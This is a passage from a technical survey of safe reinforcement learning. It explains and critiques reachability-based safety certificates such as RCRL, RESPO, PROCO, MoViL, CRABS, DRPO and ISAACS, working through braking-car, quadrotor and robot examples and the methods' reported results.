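Yu and colleagues state that if the starting states cover the largest feasible set, any policy satisfying the RCRL constraint is safe when started from any state in that set. This follows almost directly from the problem's definition, because the constraint requires V^π(s) ≤ 0 at every feasible starting state, and here those include every state in the set.

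The claim is about policies that satisfy the constraint, but the algorithm has a weaker guarantee. Under the proof's assumptions, it converges to a policy that is only locally optimal, which no small change can improve. If a multiplier reaches its cap, the policy may violate the constraint at some feasible states, which would make its feasible set smaller than the largest possible one.

Coverage is also a demanding condition. Suppose every training run for the car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of at least 50 m. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² satisfies the constraint from all of these starts, but it crashes from 40 m, where harder braking would have stopped the car in time. In the quadrotor experiment, the starting heights covered the whole permitted range, but the starting pitch angle never exceeded 0.2 radians in either direction. Some steeper angles were probably recoverable,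 and the guarantee would not extend to them.

### Learned sets against true sets

Yu and colleagues compared a learned feasible set with the true one on the double integrator, a point that moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5 in either direction. Its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. This is the braking car with a wall on each side, and here the stopping distance equals the square of the speed. The largest feasible set therefore contains about 42% of the states that currently satisfy the constraint. The learned set closely matched a numerical solution. A planner with a control barrier function found a smaller set.

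The next test was a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle of radius 1 while keeping its height within 0.5 of the circle's centre. Two thirds of the circle lies outside that corridor, so following it exactly would break the constraint. In five training runs, RCRL learned to fly without violations and tracked the circle closely inside the corridor. Two other methods, one with a single multiplier on expected cost and one with a fixed penalty in the reward, earned higher returns by leaving the corridor.

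With a barrier-function method, the quadrotor also avoided violations but flew almost horizontally, largely because of the constant the method's designers chose. With κ = 0.1, the barrier inequality lets the quadrotor approach a boundary at no more than 0.05 per second, even from the middle of the corridor. The result therefore reflects a badly chosen barrier function more than a limit of barrier functions in general. The four test runs also started from states where hovering is safe, so they don't test the edge of the learned set.

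On three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, the policy received 76 to 112 sensor readings instead of the exact state. RCRL violated the constraint least often and earned returns comparable to or better than those of the other constrained methods. All these results are for trained policies. Early in training, RCRL violated its constraints more often because it explores up to the boundary.

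### Random dynamics and the way back to safety

RCRL assumes that neither the dynamics nor the policy is random. With random transitions, averaging the safety values of possible next states can hide a serious risk. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai and colleagues present RESPO, which instead averages φ, the probability of a violation. If a state violates the constraint, its φ is 1. Otherwise, its φ is the average of φ over the possible next states. A 10% chance of reaching a state where a violation is certain therefore adds 0.1 to φ, however large the safety margin is in the other 90% of cases.

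A neural network p learns this probability, again with a discount to make the recursion converge. Because of the discount, p combines how likely a violation is with how far away it is. At γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen in 100 steps gives p = 0.37, the same as an immediate violation with a probability of 37%.

RESPO uses p to blend two objectives. With C^π(s) as the expected discounted cost of violations, it solves

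minimise over π, maximise over λ: E[(1 − p)·(−R^π + λ·C^π) + p·C^π].

Where p is 0, the policy seeks reward under the constraint that expected cost be zero. Where p is 1, it only minimises cost.

Using the total cost instead of the worst violation matters most once the agent has left the feasible set. Suppose the agent can either stay where it is and violate the constraint by 1 at every step forever, or pass through three steps with a violation of 2 each and then remain safe. Under RCRL the agent stays, because the worst violation is 1 if it stays and 2 if it leaves. RESPO uses the discounted total cost, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 for staying and about 6 for leaving, so the agent leaves.

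Ganai and colleagues prove that, with deterministic dynamics, an infinite horizon and γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy re-enters the feasible set whenever some policy can. In this example, γ has to exceed about 0.79. The proof doesn't limit how severe a violation the agent accepts on the way. That is acceptable for a drone that has strayed into a restricted zone, but not for a car that would hit a pedestrian on its quickest way back.

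RESPO's convergence proof adds a fourth learning rate for the network p, which has to learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. When Ganai and colleagues sped p up, it followed the current policy and marked states as dangerous even if a better policy could have stayed safe from them. When they slowed p down, the multiplier grew too large before p became useful. Both changes made the trained policy too cautious and reduced its reward.

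The researchers compared RESPO with RCRL and several expected-cost methods on six simulated tasks. RESPO generally earned the highest reward of the constrained methods. Where it came second, the leading method had several times as many violations. On PointButton, for example, where a robot must reach the right buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. RESPO had no violations on HalfCheetah, a running task, but had a few on other tasks, so its policies are safer than the alternatives but not persistently safe.

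Putting the worst-violation value back into RESPO raised its costs sharply. An expected-cost method with its threshold set to zero had few violations, but its reward was close to zero. RESPO's gain thus seems to come from combining the total cost with an estimate of where safety is possible.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Both RCRL and RESPO find the boundary of the safe set by crossing it. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions. However, the safety recursion takes a minimum over actions, and a network's estimate for an action missing from the data may be far too low. Taking the minimum selects these errors.

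A common remedy is reverse expectile regression, which estimates the minimum from recorded actions alone. It fits V(s) to the values Q(s, a) in the data, weighting actions safer than the current V by τ and riskier ones by 1 − τ. Suppose 10% of the recorded actions in some state have Q = −1 and the rest have Q = +1. Their average is +0.8. With τ = 0.9 the estimate is 0, and with τ = 0.99 it is −0.83, close to the true minimum of −1. If Q is accurate, the error is on the cautious side. A safe action may be too rare in the data to bring the estimate below zero.

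### Supplying the missing violations

The method fails if the data contain no violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give the example of operators who stop a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded states satisfy the constraint, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Since h is negative throughout the data, a learner has no evidence that a violation is unavoidable from any state.

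The method, PROCO, generates the missing violations by simulation. It fits several dynamics models to the safe data and simulates short trajectories from recorded states, adding noise to the policy's actions. A large language model turns a plain-language description of the constraint into a function that decides which simulated states are unsafe. PROCO tests this function on up to 100 real unsafe transitions, all of which the function should flag. It also measures the share of the safe data that the function flags, and has the language model rewrite the function if that share is too high or too low.

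The dynamics models may disagree about the next state, in which case PROCO uses the prediction with the highest safety value. If the true dynamics always lie among the predictions and every doomed state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps, the exact solution rejects every doomed state for γ close enough to 1. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that learned models rarely meet the condition on the predictions, so they also derive a lower bound on a doomed state's value that allows for model error:

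(1 − γ^t)·h_min + γ^t·E[h] − γ^t·t·Kδ.

Here t is the number of steps to the worst expected violation, E[h] is the expected constraint value at that step, h_min is the value that safe states receive, and Kδ measures the effect of model error per step. With h_min = −1, E[h] = 1, γ = 0.99 and Kδ = 0.05, the bound is +0.66 for a violation 5 steps away and −0.18 for one 20 steps away. In the second case the method is no longer guaranteed to reject the state.

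For this reason, PROCO tells the language model to make the unsafe region larger than the stated constraint requires. The car that starts 22 m from the wall hits it after 1.6 seconds. If any gap under 5 m counts as unsafe, the simulated violation comes after 1.1 seconds, so errors in the simulation have less time to build up.

Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the training data for 17 simulated tasks, then added PROCO to three existing offline methods, LSPC, CAPS and FISOR. FISOR learns the discounted safety value by reverse expectile regression. The table gives average scores over the tasks. The researchers call a policy safe if its cost is below 1.

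| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

PROCO greatly reduced violations but also lost at least half the reward. "Safe" is used loosely here. The reported scores are costs divided by 10, so a score of 0.60 means about 6 units of cost per episode, while persistent safety would require none. Longer simulations made the navigation policies less safe, as the bound would suggest, but made little difference on velocity tasks, where the models were more accurate.

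PROCO almost never certified a state as safe when a version of FISOR trained on plenty of unsafe data rejected it. This is encouraging evidence that PROCO falsely certifies few states, although that version of FISOR is also a learned certificate and may be wrong.

### Removing states round by round

Discounting shrinks or shifts the safety value. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by learning a sequence of sets instead. Its method, MoViL, is a data-driven version of the procedure that finds the viability kernel by removing states in rounds. In each round, a recorded transition is labeled 1 if it involves no violation and ends in the previous round's set, and 0 otherwise. A network learns the probability of a 1 at each state, and MoViL removes the states where this probability is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments).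 Because the labels are always 0 or 1, the effect of a distant danger doesn't shrink as it would with discounting.

A state removed by mistake never comes back, and removing it can cause other states to be removed in later rounds. MoViL therefore keeps every recorded state that is followed by enough safe steps in the data, whatever the network predicts.

Where data are thin, the learned set depends on what the recorded agents did. Wang and Zhang prove that, with deterministic dynamics, MoViL keeps a set of viable states if the recorded behaviour stays in that set with probability at least α from every state in it. The proof requires a threshold above the network's largest overestimate and no higher than α minus its largest underestimate. With errors of at most 0.05 either way and a threshold of 0.1, α must be at least 0.15. If drivers braked hard enough only 2% of the time in some region,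 MoViL may discard most of it even though the car could have stopped. The error limits must also hold at every state under consideration, which low average error on test data does not establish.

Wang and Zhang tested the learned set on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. They used 200,000 recorded transitions and compared the results with a numerical solution at 60,000 states. FVI, one of the methods in the comparison, uses the known dynamics. Overlap is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

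| Method | Overlap with the true set | Unsafe states certified | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL came closest to the true set overall and was about 65 times faster than FVI. However, FISOR certified no unsafe states, and certifying an unsafe state is a more serious error than rejecting a safe one. Discounting alone would have pushed FISOR toward certifying unsafe states, so its conservative results probably come from the expectile regression.

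MoViL stayed within the cost limit on all 17 robot and driving tasks. Its average cost was 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks, where the limit is again 1 and corresponds to 10 units per episode. FISOR's averages were 0.17 and 0.38, with lower rewards. FISOR met the limit on 16 of these tasks but on none of the 17 in PROCO's tests, which suggests that it relies heavily on recorded violations. MoViL also depends on them, because if every recorded transition is safe, every label in the first round is 1 and later rounds have no basis for removing anything.

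The deployed agent copies successful recorded behaviour, and a second network checks each action. If an action fails the check, the agent replaces it with whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost. The replacement doesn't have to pass the check, so the certificate doesn't guarantee a safe action.

### Driving at the limit of grip

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, learned a safety value from recordings of a real car driven at its limits. On a slippery road, a swerve that misses the obstacle can still send the car into a spin. They therefore compute one constraint value for the overlap between the car and the obstacle and another for the car's stability, scale the two to similar sizes, and combine them:

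h = (1/κ)·log(e^(κ·h_obstacle) + e^(κ·h_stability)).

This is a smooth approximation of the maximum of the two values. It exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.69/κ, so it is conservative.

The recordings cover only some manoeuvres, so the researchers use reverse expectile regression to avoid relying on actions that weren't recorded. They also give more weight to samples whose estimated safety value is near zero, where a small error can change whether a sample is classified as safe. This weighting makes better use of the data near the boundary, but it can't add data on manoeuvres that no driver attempted.

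The method's equation takes the worst case over a set of disturbances, such as changes in the road surface, but the training target uses only the recorded next state. With a squared-error loss, the network therefore learns an average over the disturbances that occurred, so the learned value lacks the robust guarantee that the equation describes.

Jiang and colleagues then train a steering policy with this safety value as a cost. The cost is zero wherever the value is at or below zero, and it rises with the value up to a maximum of 1. Unlike RCRL, the method limits the expected total cost and uses a single multiplier. A controller adjusts the multiplier based on the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the recent trend. The cost penalizes the policy before a collision or a spin happens, but the constraint still allows some visits to states that are not certified as safe.

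Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a real car on slippery surfaces, their policy reached its goal more often than the baselines, steered more smoothly and kept larger safety margins. The policy controls only the steering, while a separate controller holds the speed. If the drivers in the recordings also braked to escape danger, the certificate may count some states as safe even though the policy cannot avoid danger from them by steering alone.

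## Certificates that carry the learned model's uncertainty, 2021 to 2022

RCRL and RESPO learn where the safe set ends by crossing its boundary, and on a real robot each crossing is a real violation. An agent that learns a dynamics model and practises mostly in simulation can train with fewer real trials, which usually means fewer violations, but its certificate then depends on predictions that may be wrong. In 2021 and 2022, researchers built certificates that account for the model's uncertainty while the agent is still learning.

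### Five networks instead of one

Learning a model can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) matched the final performance of leading model-free methods on several simulated tasks. On the half-cheetah running task, their method needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic (SAC) and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), two standard methods that learn without a model. If both methods had the same rate of violations per step, theirs would commit 100 violations where SAC committed 800.

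Chua and colleagues used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, which scale poorly with the number of dimensions and often fit badly where the dynamics change abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance describes randomness in the system, not uncertainty from limited data, and it can take arbitrary values far from the training data.

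To capture epistemic uncertainty, they train an ensemble of networks, each on a different resampling of the recorded transitions. Each resampling draws as many transitions as the robot has recorded, with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of them. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere, so they use the disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Five networks were enough in all their experiments.

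The disagreement among the networks can be smaller than their error. If every recorded stop was on a dry road, all five networks may wrongly predict a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a wet one. The Gaussian process methods of 2017 had a formula for the width of their error bounds, given assumptions about smoothness, but ensembles have none.

Errors also compound when a simulation runs for many steps, because each prediction starts from the previous one. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from states the agent has actually visited, a method they call model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). Their first bound on the difference between simulated and real reward was so pessimistic that, according to it, the best choice would be not to use the model at all. They could justify short simulations only after measuring how well trained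 models predicted the results of new policies.

### A barrier certificate that grows with the policy

Most safe reinforcement learning methods need examples of safety violations to learn from. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aimed to avoid violations entirely, even during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts from a safe policy that earns little reward, then improves the policy, the dynamics model and a certificate together.

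In Tilt, one of their tasks, a motor controls a pole that must stay within 1.5 radians of vertical. The agent earns the most reward near 0.41 radians, the largest tilt at which the motor can hold the pole still. A pole at rest at 0.5 radians is well within the limit, but the motor is too weak to stop it from falling. An agent that slightly overshoots 0.41 radians while seeking reward can therefore reach a state from which it cannot avoid violating the constraint.

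The certificate is a function B that certifies a state when B(s) ≤ 0. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is at or below zero at the starting state.
2. B is positive at every state that violates the constraint.
3. From every certified state, the policy's action leads to another certified state, whichever of the model's predictions is right.

If all three hold and one of the predictions is right at every step, the policy never leaves the certified region, so it never violates the constraint. Luo and Ma build the first two conditions into the formula

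B(s) = log(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) + u(s) − 1.

Here f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and u is a function that is close to zero at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At s₀ the logarithm is log 2, so B is about −0.31. At an unsafe state, u exceeds 1 and the logarithm is positive, so B is positive whatever the network has learned. However, the u given for the experiments reaches 1 only when an angle or position is 1% over its limit, so the formula doesn't enforce the second condition at states less than 1% over.

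The network has to be trained to meet the third condition. The algorithm keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them, with some random noise, towards certified states from which the policy might leave the region. It then adjusts the network to remove the counterexamples it has found and searches again. The search can miss counterexamples, so finding no more of them doesn't prove that the condition holds.

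Each round of CRABS begins by collecting new data. The agent samples up to 100 noisy variations on the policy's action and takes one that all five networks in the ensemble predict will keep it in the certified region. If none qualifies, it takes the policy's own action. The algorithm then retrains the networks, updates the certificate and improves the policy. Unlike a backup policy, this policy is also trained to earn reward, but only within the certificate's limits. A penalty discourages shrinking the certified region. More accurate networks also help the region grow, because their predictions of where an action leads differ less.

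### Zero violations, after a safe start

Luo and Ma ran CRABS four times on each of four simulated tasks with two to four dimensions and recorded no violations. The comparison methods caused at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum, and hundreds on harder tasks. CRABS learned quickly at first, but SAC eventually earned more reward on two of the tasks.

Luo and Ma also tried a handcrafted function in place of the learned certificate, which led to low rewards and many violations. They designed that function to meet the first two conditions but not necessarily the third. The result is evidence that a suitable region is hard to design by hand, but it provides little evidence about barrier functions that meet all three conditions.

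The count of zero violations starts after the agent has a safe policy. To get one, Luo and Ma ran SAC for 100,000 steps, tested the policy every 10,000 steps and took the first version that was safe. SAC avoids violations only by responding to penalties, so this preparation would probably cause some on a real robot. On the two cart-pole tasks, they also trained the first dynamics models on 500 safe trajectories produced by adding noise to that policy.

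CRABS also needs a calibrated model, one whose set of predicted next states always contains the true one. Luo and Ma use the five networks' mean predictions as that set. The true next state will almost never exactly match any of the five, so in practice the method relies on the weaker condition that B is no higher at the true next state than at the prediction where B is highest. Luo and Ma call the set a coarse approximation and say they do not aim for a formal guarantee. In higher dimensions, they found it hard to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated even on data like its training data.

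### A distribution over the worst future violation

A safe starting policy is hard to obtain for complex tasks. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022), by Yu and colleagues, introduces distributional reachability policy optimisation (DRPO), which doesn't need one. DRPO allows some safety violations during training and is designed to keep them few. Yu's team includes all four researchers behind RCRL.

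Under an uncertain model, the same action can lead to many different simulated futures, each with its own worst constraint value. The distributional reachability certificate describes the whole distribution of this worst value, Q(s,a), for each state and action. Its recursion is the discounted safety equation of 2019 with random variables in place of numbers:

Q(s,a) has the same distribution as (1 − γ)·h(s,a) + γ·max{h(s,a), Q(s′,a′)}.

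The learned model gives a random next state s′, and the policy gives the next action a′. The result varies because s′ is random and Q(s′,a′) is itself uncertain.

Suppose h is −0.5 now and γ is 0.99. The next value is −0.4 with probability 90% and +0.2 with probability 10%. The recursion turns these into −0.401 and +0.193. An ordinary certificate would learn only their average, −0.34, and accept the action. The distributional certificate also learns their standard deviation, 0.18, which shows that some futures are much worse than the average.

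Yu and colleagues define the certificate as the largest value of γ^t·h along the trajectory, which always has the correct sign. But they compute it with a different discounted form, a recursion that can certify doomed states as safe. The argument that a value at or below zero means persistent safety therefore applies to the certificate as defined, but not to the value the agent uses.

### Accepting an action at one, two or three standard deviations

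A neural network can't store an arbitrary distribution, so DRPO approximates each one by a Gaussian with mean μ(s,a) and standard deviation σ(s,a). To train the network, the algorithm takes a simulated transition, draws a value from the Gaussian for the next state and action, and puts it through the recursion. It then adjusts μ and σ to make the result more probable. Over many transitions, μ moves towards the average of the results and σ towards their spread.

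The agent accepts an action if

μ(s,a) + k·σ(s,a) ≤ 0.

The left side is the β-quantile of the Gaussian, the value that Q stays at or below with probability β. The designer chooses k, which fixes β. The table applies the test to an action with μ = −0.3 and σ = 0.2. The last column uses Cantelli's inequality to give the lowest possible probability that Q ≤ 0 when an action passes the test, if Q has the stated mean and standard deviation but may not be Gaussian.

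| k | β for a Gaussian | μ + kσ | Decision | Minimum probability if the test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | −0.1 | accept | 50% |
| 2 | 97.7% | +0.1 | reject | 80% |
| 3 | 99.9% | +0.3 | reject | 90% |

For this action, the Gaussian gives a 93.3% chance that the worst value stays at or below zero, which is enough at k = 1 but not at k = 2. If more data halved σ to 0.1, the action would also pass at k = 2.

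The Gaussian assumption matters because the worst value on a trajectory can easily have a lopsided distribution, with most outcomes safe and a few very bad. If the +0.2 outcome in the earlier example has a 5% probability instead of 10%, μ is −0.37 and σ is 0.13. The action then passes at k = 2, which is supposed to limit the risk of a violation to 2.3%, but the actual risk is 5%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian may be a coarse approximation.

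### A backup policy and the larger set it allows

DRPO trains a main policy to maximise reward and a backup policy only to minimise μ + kσ. The main policy has to satisfy a certificate that depends on both policies, because μ and σ describe what happens if the agent takes the action the main policy proposes and follows the backup policy from then on.

RCRL was stricter because it evaluated the future under the main policy. Suppose a driver travelling at 20 m/s normally brakes at 4 m/s² but can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. RCRL's rule requires a gap of 50 m, while DRPO's requires only 25 m plus the distance the car travels before emergency braking starts. A perfect backup policy never has a higher quantile than the main policy, so every state allowed under the main policy is also allowed under the backup policy. DRPO's main policy learns to satisfy the constraint through a multiplier for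 each state, as in RCRL, but with μ + kσ in place of the safety value.

Yu and colleagues' verbal definition of the stricter set does not match their formula. In words, the set contains the states from which a given policy never violates the constraint. The formula requires min over a of Q^π(s,a) ≤ 0, which lets the agent take any first action and follow the policy only afterwards. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the driver who brakes at 4 m/s² could brake at 8 m/s² for the first step and would then stop in about 48 m. Under the formula, the set therefore includes a gap of 49 m, from which the policy alone would fail. This matters less in DRPO's final formulation, where a free first action adds nothing because a perfect backup policy already takes the action that minimises the quantile.

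During training, the agent tests each action that the main policy proposes. If μ + kσ is above zero, it takes the backup policy's action instead. This can be needlessly cautious when a small correction would do, so during evaluation the agent searches between the two actions. It considers

w·(proposed action) + (1 − w)·(backup action)

for w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. According to the text, it should pick the acceptable action nearest to the proposed one, which means the largest acceptable w. The printed formula takes the smallest.

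Suppose the main policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², the backup policy proposes 8 m/s², and any braking of at least 5 m/s² passes the test. The largest acceptable w is then 0.5, which gives 5 m/s², and the smallest is 0, which gives 8 m/s². The printed rule picks the smallest, so it returns the backup action whenever that action passes, which makes the search pointless. This is probably a misprint, since the stated aim of the search is to avoid excessive caution.

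### Four tasks and seven other methods

Yu and colleagues tested DRPO on four simulated tasks. In Cartpole-Move, which comes from Luo and Ma, the agent has to push a cart as far as it can to one side without dropping the pole or passing a position limit. Quadrotor is a circle-tracking task like the one in the RCRL experiments. In CarGoal and PointGoal, both from Safety Gym, a robot drives to a goal among five hazards. It senses the hazards through simulated lidar, so the algorithm also has to learn the constraint function.

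| Method | Learned dynamics model | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | no | limits expected cost |
| PPO-Lagrangian | no | limits expected cost |
| SAC-Lagrangian | no | limits expected cost |
| Conservative Safety Critic | no | deliberately overestimates the chance of failure |
| RCRL | no | limits the worst violation |
| MBPO | yes | none |
| Safe MBPO | yes | heavily penalises unsafe simulated trajectories |

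Yu and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds. DRPO accumulated the fewest training violations on all four tasks and ended with policies that almost never violated the constraint. On every task except Cartpole-Move, it also reached a policy without violations earlier than most of the other methods. Its reward was comparable to theirs, though sometimes slightly lower. The violation counts appear only as curves, without totals.

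Some of this advantage comes simply from using a model. MBPO and Safe MBPO also had fewer training violations than the model-free methods because they needed fewer real steps, even though MBPO ignores the constraint. DRPO also violated the constraint during training. Like most of the other methods, it began by collecting data with a random policy, for 1,000 to 5,000 steps depending on the task. CRABS was left out of the comparison because it needs a safe starting policy.

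Yu and colleagues then tested the algorithm on Quadrotor and CarGoal with parts removed. A version with neither the uncertainty estimate nor the backup policy already performed well. Adding either one reduced training violations, and the full algorithm had the fewest.

The version with the uncertainty estimate but no backup policy was safer on average, but it still sometimes violated the constraint during evaluation. Yu and colleagues attribute these violations to the cap on the multiplier, which, as in RCRL, lets a gain in reward outweigh a small violation. The backup policy stopped the remaining violations by checking each action and taking over whenever the value was positive, however small.

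In another test on CarGoal, Yu and colleagues switched the backup policy off and varied k from −1 to 3. Violations fell as k rose, and at high values the final policy was almost entirely safe. Reward hardly changed, which they attribute to the model's shrinking uncertainty. They concluded that k = 2 was enough. In the main experiments they used k = 2 for Cartpole-Move and Quadrotor but only k = 1, a nominal 84.1%, for the two navigation tasks.

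The last comparison, also on CarGoal, tested the larger set. The main policy earned more reward when constrained by the backup policy's certificate than when constrained by its own, with about the same number of violations.

### What safety with probability β assumes

Yu and colleagues state that if the β-quantile is at or below zero, the trajectory stays safe with probability at least β. This assumes that the learned distribution covers the true safety value. A Gaussian gives every interval some probability, so it trivially covers the true value even when it is badly wrong, and the claim needs a stronger condition. For the claim to hold with k = 2, no more than 2.3% of the actions whose quantile is exactly zero could lead to a violation.

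The training doesn't enforce this. The algorithm fits σ to the spread of its own simulations, and real transitions affect that spread only through the learned networks. If all five networks predict dry-road braking on a wet road, their simulations will give similar results. For the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, μ would be about −5. With a σ of 0.5, the action would pass even at k = 3, although the car can't stop in time.

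Yu and colleagues argue that learning reduces the difference between the simulated and true certificates, so that the quantile eventually covers the true value. This is plausible where the agent has plenty of data, but σ shrinks as the networks come to agree, and the method can't check whether the error shrinks as fast. The experiments measured violations and reward, but not how often the certificate accepted a doomed action. The results are therefore evidence that a higher k helps, but they don't show that k = 2 delivers 97.7%.

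Even an exact distribution would not limit the risk over a whole episode to 1 − β, because the probability is for taking one action and then following the backup policy. The agent instead proposes a new action at the next step and can accept the same risk again. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing an immediate violation, and the backup policy is always safe afterwards. The action meets a 97.7% requirement every time, but after 100 such steps, the chance of having avoided a violation is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

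### When a lasting error counts as noise

The risks in that example accumulate because each step carries a new, independent risk. A model error, however, persists from step to step. If a car's brakes are weaker than predicted, they are weaker at every step. DRPO treats model error as if it were also independent at each step, picking one of the five networks at random every time, so one simulated stop can follow several incompatible versions of the dynamics.

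Suppose four networks predict a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² and one predicts 6. If the simulation picks a network at random at every step, the deceleration averages 7.6 m/s², and a stop from 20 m/s takes about 26 m. If the network that predicts 6 is right, the car needs 33.3 m. With a step length of 0.1 seconds, the standard deviation of the simulated stopping distance is only about 0.6 m, because the high and low draws largely cancel. The table compares the two ways of simulating a stop with a gap of 30 m.

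| | New network at each step | Same network throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stopping distance | about 26 m | 25 m (four networks) or 33.3 m (one) |
| μ | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| σ | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| μ + 2σ | −2.4 | +3.3 |
| Decision at k = 2 | accept | reject |

The means are similar, but the first method loses most of the uncertainty. Even at k = 3, it would accept any gap above about 28 m. Shortening the step to 0.02 seconds would reduce the certificate's σ to about 0.3 m without any new data.

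Redrawing the network at each step understates dangers that build up over many steps, but it overstates dangers that a single step can cause. Suppose four networks predict that a ledge will hold a robot, and a fifth predicts that it will give way at the next step, wherever the robot stands. If the fifth network has a one-in-five chance of being right, the robot has a one-in-five chance of falling. But a ten-step simulation that redraws the network each time has an 89% chance of using the fifth at least once, and therefore of predicting a fall.

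Chua and colleagues had already described both options in 2018. They pointed out that keeping one network throughout a simulation reflects the assumption that the true dynamics don't change over time, and allows the two kinds of uncertainty to be separated. Redrawing became common because it helps stop a policy from exploiting the errors of any one network. It was the most reliable way to do this in the experiments reported in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), where keeping one network for a whole episode left more room for such overfitting. MBPO also redraws, and DRPO builds on MBPO. Redrawing is useful for training a policy because no single network's error lasts, but this makes it less suitable for measuring how much harm a lasting error could do.

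Keeping the same network for each ten-step simulation would not fix DRPO. Its recursion combines one simulated step with the learned distribution at the next state, and that distribution mixes all five networks. The car's speed and gap don't indicate which network produced them, so the recursion effectively redraws the network anyway. A certificate could avoid this by learning a separate safety value for each network and comparing the results at the end.

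Research on expected reward makes the same distinction. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) separates distributional reinforcement learning, which describes the randomness of outcomes in one environment, from Bayesian methods, which describe uncertainty about which environment is the true one. DRPO adapts its recursion from distributional reinforcement learning but interprets the resulting variance as epistemic uncertainty, which is what Bayesian methods describe. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a Bayesian algorithm that learns quantiles of the expected reward across the environments consistent with the data. A safety version would need to replace the expected reward with the worst violation.

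The share of five networks that predict a violation moves in steps of 20%, so it can't support a figure like 97.7%. The simplest alternative is to require all five to predict safety, as CRABS does at every step. In the braking example, an exact certificate of this kind would therefore require the full 33.3 m. A single inaccurate network can then make the agent much too cautious. If all five networks predict 8 m/s², CRABS would also accept a gap of 25 m on the wet road.

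## Training against a worst-case disturbance, from 2023

DRPO's simulated stopping distances were too short partly because high and low draws from its five networks cancelled out. The draws can't cancel out if an opponent chooses the most harmful prediction at every step, which in the braking example would always be the weakest brakes. The resulting certificate classes a state as safe, without giving a probability, if the agent can respect its constraint whatever the opponent does within a stated limit.

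Control theorists had long used grids to solve the game between an agent and an opponent that chooses the worst-case disturbance, but only for systems with few dimensions. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022), published in conference proceedings in 2023, replaces the grid with neural networks and trains the opponent alongside the agent.

### Two policies that train together

The safety value in ISAACS follows the discounted equation of 2019, except that an opponent now chooses a disturbance d from a bounded set:

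V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min over a of max over d of max{h(s), V(s′)}.

One network estimates this value for each state, action and disturbance. A second network is the backup policy, which chooses actions that lower the value, and a third is the disturbance policy, which tries to raise it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The backup policy first learns without any disturbance. The disturbance policy then learns to defeat this fixed backup policy.
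2. In each new episode, the backup policy faces an opponent drawn from a leaderboard of past disturbance policies. Opponents that win more often have a higher chance of selection.
3. The algorithm updates the value network and the disturbance policy several times for each update of the backup policy. The opponent can therefore adapt to the current backup policy before that policy changes.
4. From time to time, the leading policies on each side play one another, and the algorithm drops the weakest.

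The leaderboard makes it harder for the backup policy to specialise against its latest opponent. A car that has just learned to resist pushes to the left still faces earlier opponents that pushed it to the right.

### Simulating the backup policy before each action

Hsu and colleagues use a runtime check because they don't trust the trained networks to guarantee safety. Before the robot takes a proposed action, the check simulates that action for one step and the backup policy for the next H steps, with no disturbance. It then computes linear corrections that steer the robot back towards this simulated path whenever a disturbance pushes it away.

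The check next computes a region around the path that should contain every state the robot could reach. At each step, it moves the region forward using a linear approximation of the dynamics and enlarges it to cover all permitted disturbances and the approximation error. The robot may take the proposed action only if the region avoids the forbidden states at every step and the corrections stay within its motors' limits. Otherwise, the robot continues with the last plan that passed.

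This check does not use the learned disturbance policy. If it did, a simulation could end safely only because a poor disturbance policy failed to produce a disturbance that would have caused a failure. A poor backup policy is less dangerous. It makes the filter too cautious, because its simulated path may fail where a better policy would succeed.

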